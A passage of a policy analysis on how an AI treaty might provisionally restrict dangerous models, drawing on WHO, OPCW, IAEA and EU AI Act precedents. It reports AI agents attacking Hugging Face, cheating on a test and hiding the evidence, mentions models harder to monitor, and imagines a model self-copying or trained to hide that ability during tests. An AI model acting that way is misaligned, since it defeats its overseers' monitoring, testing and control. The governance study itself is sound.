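Several governments did the opposite. The United States, which had left WHO, barred entry for thirty days to non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. It later extended the ban to permanent residents, according to International Business Times UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026). The declaration had not covered South Sudan. Reza Khabook, a legal researcher, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries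 for ninety days and linked the measure to the football World Cup.

Countries closer to the outbreak imposed restrictions too. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had travelled through the DRC in the previous 30 days (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). Uganda suspended direct flights to the DRC, as well as bus and boat crossings.

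Such measures can be legal under Article 43 of the Regulations, which allows governments to go further than WHO recommends if they have scientific grounds and choose measures no more restrictive than necessary. Khabook argues that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with these conditions, partly because studies of earlier outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease without preventing it. Governments must notify WHO of their measures within 48 hours, and WHO can ask them to reconsider a ban but cannot cancel it.

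Tedros warned at the end of May that travel restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly. Uganda's experience shows why. By the time he visited in June, the country had 19 confirmed cases, 14 of them imported or among carers of imported patients, and no known spread in the wider community. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) reports that Ugandan officials said global agencies had hurt the country's tourism by reporting its cases together with the DRC's. Tedros said WHO had since corrected this.

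The declaration also had some of its intended effects. WHO released another $3.4 million from its emergency fund, and the European Union provided €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. It is impossible to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. Khabook says the money still fell well short of what the response needed.

An alarm about an AI model could lead to similar overreactions. If a director-general reported a dangerous ability in one Chinese model, other governments might ban every Chinese model, including those without the ability. China would then have good reason not to report the next dangerous ability. Inaction is also likely. The developer's own government might do nothing because it expected to gain from the model. A recommendation cannot prevent either response. A binding order could prevent inaction if the government obeyed it, but to prevent overreaction it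 would also need an explicit limit on the restrictions other members could add.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

Governments that dislike an international official's decisions can also try to remove the official. In 1997 José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check whether states comply with the ban on those weapons. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term due to run until May 2005.

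In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked the organization's director-general, José Bustani, to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale, among other failings. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have allowed inspections there while the US government was considering war.

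The United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then asked for a special session of the full Conference of member states. On 22 April the Conference voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss Bustani immediately.

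Abstentions had helped Bustani in the Council, but they did not count in the Conference, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Under that rule, the Council's vote of 17 to 5 would also have passed.

Bustani took his case to the tribunal, a court run by the International Labour Organization that hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the court had no jurisdiction, because the Director-General was not an ordinary staff member and his dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the organisation's highest body had made it for political reasons.

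The judges then ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. The Conference had acted "at the insistent request of the United States" and had given extremely vague reasons. The judges reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, all its officials would be vulnerable to political pressure. They left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after the official had a chance to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, a chance Bustani had not been given.

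The tribunal set the decision aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, but the tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, minus any money it had already paid him for leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs.

### What protection from dismissal can do

The ruling means that member states must state and prove their reasons for dismissing the head of an organisation, so their dissatisfaction alone is not enough. That makes a dismissal harder, and it might discourage governments that care about their legal reputation.

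The tribunal's ruling would not have protected a provisional restriction. It came almost 15 months after the dismissal, and a restriction on an AI model might last only weeks, so a successor could have lifted it long before the tribunal ruled. The OPCW also paid the compensation, rather than the government that had pressed for the dismissal, so the ruling did little to deter that government from trying again.

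Employment law also cannot stop a government from withholding money. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to do so if he stayed. A state can also wait for the official's term to end and oppose a renewal. Knowing this may be enough to influence the official's decision about that state's companies.

A treaty could address some of these problems. It could give the director-general one non-renewable term and allow removal only after an independent body had found misconduct. It could also keep a restriction in force after the director-general who imposed it leaves, until another body has reviewed the evidence. Governments would then gain less by removing the director-general. Funding is harder to protect because, even if a treaty makes contributions compulsory, they are hard to collect from a large state that refuses to pay.

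A single decision-maker is appealing largely because everyone knows whom to hold responsible, but strong protection against removal weakens that accountability. It would also protect an official who had come under a developer's influence, as long as nobody could prove misconduct. The conflict between protection and accountability is less severe if governments can overturn a decision without dismissing the person who made it, so that a director-general can keep the job after an honest mistake.

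### From advice to binding orders

WHO's experience supports giving a director-general the power to issue recommendations more than the power to issue binding orders. Governments could have made the Director-General's advice compulsory when they revised the Regulations. WHO's *Reference document* (2023), which set out their proposed amendments, included a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of a temporary recommendation. The text adopted in 2024 kept the word, even though the governments had just been through a pandemic.

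Governments might have been less willing to let one official declare emergencies if the declarations had legal force. A government that disagrees with a recommendation can decline to follow it, so it has little need for a fast appeal, and the International Health Regulations don't provide one. Disputes between a government and WHO over how to interpret or apply the Regulations go to the World Health Assembly, which normally meets once a year. An AI developer whose product was under a binding order would need a faster appeal.

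The incentives also differ. A state with an Ebola outbreak may lose trade and tourism when WHO declares an emergency, but it can also expect money, staff and supplies. An AI developer's home government would receive no comparable help. It would have to delay its own company, mainly for the benefit of people elsewhere, and it might worry that a rival country would use the time to catch up. Cooperation by the DRC and Uganda is therefore weak evidence that a leading AI power would obey an order.

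Still, advice can have some legal effect through domestic law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited the WHO's emergency declaration in executive decrees and used it to justify restrictions, and courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful, according to Völkerrechtsblog. An AI treaty could make this effect automatic by requiring each member to pass a law under which a declaration by the director-general would suspend the release of a named model for a fixed period. The company would receive the order from its own government and could challenge it in that country's courts.

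Such a law would make the official's decision binding in practice, so the treaty would need safeguards that the health rules lack. The director-general would have to identify the capability threshold the model crossed and give the developer the evidence, with any secrets removed. The order could cover the release of that model but not the developer's other work. It would need to expire much sooner than the three months WHO allows for its advice, perhaps within the thirty days some draft AI treaties propose. In the example of the self-copying model, a thirty-day order issued on day 5 would last until day 35, two weeks after the planned release. The treaty's members would not meet for another six months, so without a faster way to confirm the order, the developer could release the model as soon as it expired.

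## Should a standing scientific panel decide?

A director-general who restricts a model has to rely on experts to interpret the technical evidence. A treaty could instead let those experts trigger restrictions themselves. No AI law does this, though the European Union's AI Act comes closest. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally warn the regulator about a particular model, and the regulator can then limit the model's availability or take it off the market.

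### How the EU panel issues an alert

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, with advice from a 60-member scientific panel. The Act calls a formal warning from the panel a "qualified alert".

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The second ground is more mechanical, since the Act presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant.

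The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but requires a majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60, to approve it. Abstaining or not replying therefore has the same effect as voting no. If 15 members took no part, the alert would need 31 of the other 45, or more than two-thirds. The panel's rules must also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel could use that procedure for alerts, missing replies would help an alert pass.

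Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close it. The office can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. It must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, before taking any measures. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes the expected result of an alert as "follow-ups, such as investigations", so an alert doesn't restrict anything by itself.

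The power to restrict a model belongs to the European Commission. *Article 93* lets it ask a company to comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if a formal evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal. Although the article uses the word "request", a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can talk to the company first, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding.

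The Commission can use these powers without an alert, so the panel cannot block a restriction by staying silent. But Article 93 was not written for provisional restrictions. It sets no expiry date and does not require a second body to confirm the decision.

In the example of the self-copying model, suppose the panel learned of the problem on day 1 and sent a complete alert on day 5. The AI Office would have until day 19, two days before the planned release, to respond, and its first response might be to ask the developer for information. The developer could also argue that a power to limit a model's availability on the market does not apply to an unreleased model.

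### The panel's first six months

The panel does not appear to have issued any alert by late November 2026. The European Commission mentions none on its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, or in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November. A confidential alert is still possible, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but not its alerts.

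The panel's late start may be one reason for the lack of alerts. According to Bertuzzi (2025) of the news service MLex, the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments only on 1 June 2026, so the panel existed for two months of that year.

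Governments also limited whom the Commission could choose. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, writes that member states pressed for national quotas. Each state was to have at least one expert on the panel if a qualified person applied, and 48 of the 60 seats were to go to Europeans. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to put expertise first and appoint people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies.

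The panel was in place when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Later that month, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while lawyers contested the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to the two companies. The office asked for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to go further, through evaluations, removal from the market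 and fines.

None of this shows how fast the panel could act in an emergency, because it may never have tried to issue an alert. But the 80 days suggest that the right to warn is of limited use unless somebody has the job of calling the members together.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from every region, but there is no regulator for it to alert. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, and confirmed its 40 members in early 2026. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, as SpaceDaily reported. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political" mandate to record where scientists agree and disagree. The panel's work should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

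The panel can publish short thematic briefs between its regular reports. It released the first, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the main finding, that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together in a real one: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it.

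According to the brief, the agents set out to cheat on a test and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response all failed at once. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

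This work was careful, and quick for a UN body, which released it unedited so leaders could see it during the General Assembly. But it was still far too slow to trigger provisional restrictions. The announcement called for better safeguards, but not for restrictions on any particular model.

The panel could raise an alarm in a brief, but no state would have to respond, or even attend a meeting. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the first brief and noted a call for states to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would add a duty to meet. The scientific panel might then determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, if it had access to models before their release.

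### Proposals to let experts order a pause

Some treaty proposals would give experts more than an advisory role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which training a model with more than a set amount of computation would require close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

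The treaty is conditional because development can continue until the assessors find such a risk. The treaty would also put the assessors in contact with a developer before an emergency. In the self-copying example, the institutes might already have the test results on day 1, while the EU panel would first have to learn that a problem existed.

However, most AI safety institutes are government bodies, so their staff, unlike members of a standing scientific panel, do not serve as independent individuals. Governments can also change their priorities. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network would need a voting rule as well. If every institute had to agree, the developer's government could use its own institute to protect the company. Under majority voting, foreign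 institutes could stop a company over its own government's objection.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower job for experts. A panel would meet regularly to revise a general rule, the amount of computation above which training must stop, rather than judge individual companies' models. It could, for example, lower the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than earlier models had needed.

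They prefer computation limits because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for. This is a serious problem for any panel that relies on tests to find new capabilities, but it matters less once someone has seen the behaviour. After a developer's staff have watched a model copy itself, for example, a panel knows what to look for and can ask other testers to reproduce it.

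### What experts can settle

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have its institutes decide whether a risk is unacceptable, which is only partly a scientific question. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related arrangement in which a council of experts decides when states can relax limits on AI. Finke argues that governments might reject the council's judgement because they weigh the dangers differently, for instance by worrying more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts overall. He expects governments to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join a treaty that includes one.

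Governments could find it harder to let a panel impose limits than to accept the power Finke discusses, which is a council's power to refuse to relax limits that governments have already agreed to. A panel with trigger power would create new restrictions that no government had specifically approved. But a provisional restriction might last only thirty days, while a refusal to relax a limit could last for years. Finke also assumes that governments will care less about sovereignty if they believe the danger is very large, so a serious incident could make them more willing to defer to a panel.

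His objection applies to some of the questions behind a restriction more than others. The self-copying model raises at least four.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the model copy itself to an outside server? | Server records and repeated tests |
| Would it do so in ordinary use? | Tests, plus a forecast from them |
| How much harm might follow? | A forecast with wide uncertainty |
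| Is avoiding that harm worth the delay? | A choice between competing interests |

A panel can answer the first question with more authority than a director-general or a group of diplomats. It can also give the best available answer to the second and third if it reports the uncertainty and any disagreement among its members. The fourth question is political, because the people who would benefit from the restriction are often not the ones it would burden.

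The symbols from the earlier model of speed and accuracy help separate the forecast from the choice. Let *q* be the panel's estimate of the chance that a particular model is dangerous, *H* the avoidable harm, and *C* the cost of a restriction that starts at once. The expected benefit of that restriction is q·H, so a government should want it when *q* is greater than C/H.

Suppose every government agrees that H is 400 units. Most expect to lose 4 units from a restriction, so they would want one if *q* were above 1 per cent. The developer's home country expects to lose 20 units, so it would want one only if *q* were above 5 per cent. If the panel estimates *q* at 3 per cent, the home country can accept the panel's whole report and still oppose the restriction. A panel with trigger power would have to choose between the two positions, and its members' scientific training does not equip them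 to decide which is right.

Governments could make that choice in advance by writing the threshold into the treaty. For example, they could require a 30-day delay for any model that copied itself to an outside server without human help in at least two of 20 tests. The panel would then decide only whether the model had met that threshold. Finke mentions autonomous self-replication as an ability a treaty could restrict directly, but warns that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to evade them. A developer might train its model not to copy itself during the tests without removing its ability to do so.

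Test results can also be less final than they look. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An honest panel could have cleared the system and had to reverse its finding a week later.

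A precise threshold also cannot cover an ability that nobody foresaw, and such abilities are the main reason to have a trigger. The treaty could add a general ground, such as a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, but deciding whether a case fits it raises the political question again. The two grounds for an EU alert differ in the same way. A panel can check a figure of 10^25 FLOP against records, but it has to use judgement to decide whether there is a "concrete identifiable risk". A treaty could reasonably let a panel impose a short restriction when a model crosses a threshold that states have already defined. Under the general ground, the panel has a good claim to propose a restriction but a much weaker claim to impose one.

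### The 2009 influenza dispute

Even a panel that answers only scientific questions needs people to believe its answers. WHO had trouble being believed after it declared the H1N1 influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, some of it under contracts that took effect with the declaration. The disease was milder than many had feared, and much of the vaccine went unused. Critics asked whether drug companies had influenced WHO's decision to declare a pandemic.

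In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that scientists who had helped to write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza had done paid work for drug companies with a stake in it. WHO had not published these ties alongside the guidance. It was also keeping the names of all its Emergency Committee members except the chair secret, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the secrecy that month and complained that governments had wasted public money.

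WHO published the members' names in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. Several had declared links to industry, such as consulting fees or research funding, but WHO had decided that none of these was serious enough to exclude anyone.

An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's response and reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's advice or decisions. But it found WHO's handling of conflicts of interest inadequate and criticised the secrecy, which had increased suspicion. It recommended publishing the names and affiliations of Emergency Committee members and setting clearer standards on conflicts. WHO now publishes the members' names and has tightened its rules on declaring interests.

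The review is good evidence against the accusation of bribery or direct pressure. Interviews and documents are less likely to reveal whether years of working with an industry affected what the advisers considered reasonable. The review also came almost two years after the declaration, which would be far too late to reassure anyone about a thirty-day restriction. A panel with trigger power would need to disclose its members' interests before making any decision.

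The commercial incentives would also differ. Vaccine makers stood to gain from an alarm in 2009. An AI developer would normally lose from a restriction on its own model, but its competitors could gain customers.

### Dependence on AI laboratories

The EU's rules already apply the main lesson of 2009. The panel's secretariat must publish the members' names, careers and declared interests, and no member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

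This ban applies only during a member's two-year term, and the regulation sets no waiting period before a former member can take a job at a laboratory. Experts who hope for such a job might not want to offend a future employer. The ban also covers only the expert's own jobs and contracts. If an expert works for a research group that tests models for OpenAI, the contract may be between OpenAI and the group. The expert's declaration should reveal the connection, but the connection does not automatically disqualify them.

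The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office requested, either as rapporteur (the lead author) or as a contributor. The regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Most members work in universities, so they would have to fit an urgent alert around their jobs. Members of a panel with trigger power would need to be on call, and the treaty would have to provide a budget for this that neither the companies nor any one government controlled.

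The pool of people who understand the most advanced models is also small. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR, among others, to help it spot signs of models escaping human oversight. METR also reviewed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. This overlap isn't improper, but it means a regulator and the company it is investigating may both depend on the same few specialists.

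Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it might seem. He also supports licensing frontier AI. Experts are entitled to such opinions, and excluding everyone who holds one would remove many of the best-informed people. But a government trying to protect its own company could cite his support for licensing to argue that he had made up his mind before seeing the evidence.

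The panel's most serious dependence is on the companies' data. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents shortly before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the EU panel wants more information from a company, at least 20 of its 60 members must authorise the rapporteur to ask for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to consider the request and may refuse it. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, can see what the company provides. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would then have to come from members who had not seen that material.

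Adding more experts does not solve this problem. Suppose 15 experts judge a model independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Now suppose the developer's report has a one-in-five chance of leaving out the decisive test result and misleading most of the group. The majority will then be right only about 76 per cent of the time. Increasing the panel from 15 to 60 would raise that to about 80 per cent, and no larger panel could do better.

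Independent testing would help more. A treaty could give the panel its own technical staff, with the right to examine a model on the developer's computers before release. It would also need a penalty for developers that refuse, because otherwise a company could prevent a finding against its model by keeping the testers out. An unexplained refusal could be grounds for a short restriction, which would end once the testers had the access they needed.

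## Should an executive council decide?

Scientists have no special claim to decide whether avoiding a possible harm is worth delaying a product. An executive council would leave that decision to governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has such a council. It met nine days after a nerve-agent poisoning in 2018, but the OPCW's members took more than two years to add the agent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

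### Why treaties create small councils

A full meeting of a treaty's members is slow to call. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, which normally meet once a year in a Conference. Under its *Article VIII The Organization*, a member that wants a special session needs the support of a third of the membership, and may then have to wait 30 days. The Convention's Executive Council has only 41 members. It holds three regular sessions a year and can meet between them as often as necessary, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

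The council used this flexibility after 4 March 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. It discussed the case at a regular session on 13 March, and Russia and Britain then each asked for an extra meeting. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) dates both meetings to within a week of the Director-General's notice of the request.

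In the earlier model of speed and accuracy, the council takes 15 days to act. If it decided at a first meeting on day 6 with the same accuracy, its net benefit at 20 units of avoidable harm would be 0.78 per report, compared with 0.30 for the fast official. The official would do better only if avoidable harm exceeded about 41 units. A council need not be slow merely because its members have to assemble, since the delay comes from getting them to agree.

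### Seats, quorum and votes

The distribution of seats determines whose consent counts. On the OPCW council, Western Europe and its associated states have ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Members serve two-year terms. Sixteen of the seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. These states know the industry and have the most factories to open to inspectors, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

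The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) favors technically advanced states in choosing its 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, mainly for their nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers always have a seat. The agency's full membership elects the other 22.

The voting rule then determines how many members can prevent a decision. The OPCW council counts votes against its whole membership:

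| Decision | Votes needed | Members who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 21 of 41 | 21 |
| Substance | 28 of 41 | 14 |
| Stopping a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | 11 |

As with the EU panel's alerts, a missing vote therefore counts as a no. If ten delegations had no instructions from their capitals, 28 of the other 31 would have to agree. Delegates are most likely to lack instructions in an emergency, so the rule makes urgent decisions especially difficult.

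The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, provided two-thirds of its 35 members attend. Delegates who lack instructions from their governments are therefore less likely to hold up a decision, but if only the minimum of 24 members attend and all of them vote, 13 can commit everyone. An AI treaty with that rule could restrict a model quickly, but the government that had to enforce the order could point out that most of the council had not voted for it.

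The OPCW council can vote, but it has usually tried to reach consensus, which lets any member slow a decision down. The possibility of a vote limits such delays, since a member that refuses every compromise may be outvoted and win no concessions.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also allows any party that suspects a violation to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it.

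The accusing state sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing an inspection team. The inspected state must receive the request at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive in the country. It can protect sensitive equipment and unrelated secrets, but it must give enough access to establish the relevant facts.

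The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a vote of three-quarters of all its members. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that decision. If both sit on the council, the 31 votes needed have to come from the remaining 39 members, so any nine of them can keep the inspection going. The council's discussions must not delay the inspectors.

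Afterwards, the council reviews the inspectors' report. It considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, the council can examine whether it should pay some of the costs.

Governments have been reluctant to use this power. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, and prominent accusations have gone through other channels. Kelle recounts that after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain did not use the formal procedures in Article IX, even though Russia suggested starting with the one for bilateral clarification. Britain instead invited OPCW experts to come and collect samples. Ukraine (2026) told the council that after three such visits to its territory, independent laboratories had confirmed the presence of CS, a riot-control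 agent.

An invitation avoids a confrontation over access because the state that wants the evidence controls the site. But samples may identify a chemical without showing who used it. In November 2026, Britain was still calling for the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

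The lack of requests has several plausible explanations. The accused state may have time to remove evidence, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, who might also expect a retaliatory request. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but it is hard to tell whether an unused power is deterring violators or intimidating accusers. The 12-hour vote remains untested.

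An AI treaty could copy this default rule. One state's request would suspend a model's release unless three-quarters of the council voted within 12 hours to let it proceed. In the example of the self-copying model, the restriction could begin on day 2, almost three weeks before the planned release.

However, an unjustified inspection disrupts the inspected state for a few days and perhaps exposes some secrets, whereas an unjustified restriction would reduce a developer's sales, possibly to the benefit of a competing company in the state that requested it. A safer version would let an ordinary majority cancel the restriction and require the requesting state to submit its evidence at the start. Making that state compensate the developer for abusive requests would discourage them, but it might also make honest governments as reluctant to act as the convention's members have been.

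### How the Novichok agents joined the list

The Salisbury poison belonged to a group of nerve agents called Novichoks, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The convention already prohibited their use, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But they were not on Schedule 1, the list of chemicals subject to the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out how to change that list. A state submits a proposal, and the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it. The council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends adoption and no state objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If any state objects, the question goes to the next Conference. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the council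 recommends another period or the Conference sets one.

The dates below come mainly from the Conference's decisions, reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). CBW Events (2019) gives the date of the objection, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the last two dates.

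| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose the listing | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| The council recommends it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| The Conference adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| The Director-General notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
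| The listing takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days. The council's stage took 90 days, including the 59 the Director-General spent on the evaluation. Two longer delays came from other parts of the procedure.

The first was the 226 days before anyone made a proposal. Guatemala raised the idea of changing the list at the council's meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But only a state can start the procedure, and Kelle writes that the governments asking the secretariat to act did not fully appreciate this. An AI treaty could avoid such a gap by letting its scientific panel or director-general make proposals too.

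The second was the 232 days between Russia's objection and the Conference's decision. Russia had dissociated itself from the council's consensus in January without opposing it, so the recommendation went through. Russia then objected five days before the deadline. One objection could not defeat the proposal, because the Conference can decide by two-thirds of those voting, but it postponed the decision until the annual meeting.

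Russia used the time to negotiate. It had proposed adding five groups of chemicals in November 2018. The council rejected the proposal in February 2019 because the secretariat found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, so this proposal also went to the Conference. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) calls this a victory for diplomacy.

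Their judgement seems fair for a permanent rule. The delay led to a longer list and to formal agreement from the state that Britain had accused of the attack. But a provisional restriction cannot wait for that kind of agreement. Even without an objection, the listing would have taken 360 days from proposal to effect if each stage had run to its deadline. The convention has no procedure for listing a chemical temporarily while its members negotiate.

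Delay also gives states time to avoid the new duties. In April 2018, Russia announced plans to demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it was gone before the listing took effect. A developer with 180 days' notice of a restriction could similarly finish a training run or publish a model's weights.

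The list was soon out of date as well. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on it. The OPCW found that the agent's structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. If a council restricts a capability by describing one model's behaviour too exactly, developers may be able to release something very similar.

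### North Korea and the IAEA Board

A council can make a decision but lack the means to enforce it, as the IAEA's Board discovered in 1993. North Korea had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors began work there in May 1992. North Korea said it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, only once, obtaining about 90 grams in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. Two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex appeared to contain waste that might show how much plutonium it had.

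Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection, which would take inspectors beyond the places they routinely visited. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

| Date in 1993 | Event | Days after request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix requests the special inspection | 0 |
| 25 February | The Board calls on North Korea to allow it | 16 |
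| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty | 31 |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the case to the UN Security Council | 51 |
| 11 May | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply | 91 |
| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, a day before it would take effect | 122 |

The Board voted for the referral by a wide margin, 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four members abstaining. But the Security Council's resolution, on which China and Pakistan abstained, imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and a 1994 agreement between the two countries froze its plutonium programme. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

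The Board's decisions still had some value because they confirmed that the suspicion did not come from Washington alone and gave other governments a legal basis for pressure. The Board could also withdraw benefits, but when it suspended most of its technical aid to North Korea in June 1994, the country left the agency within days.

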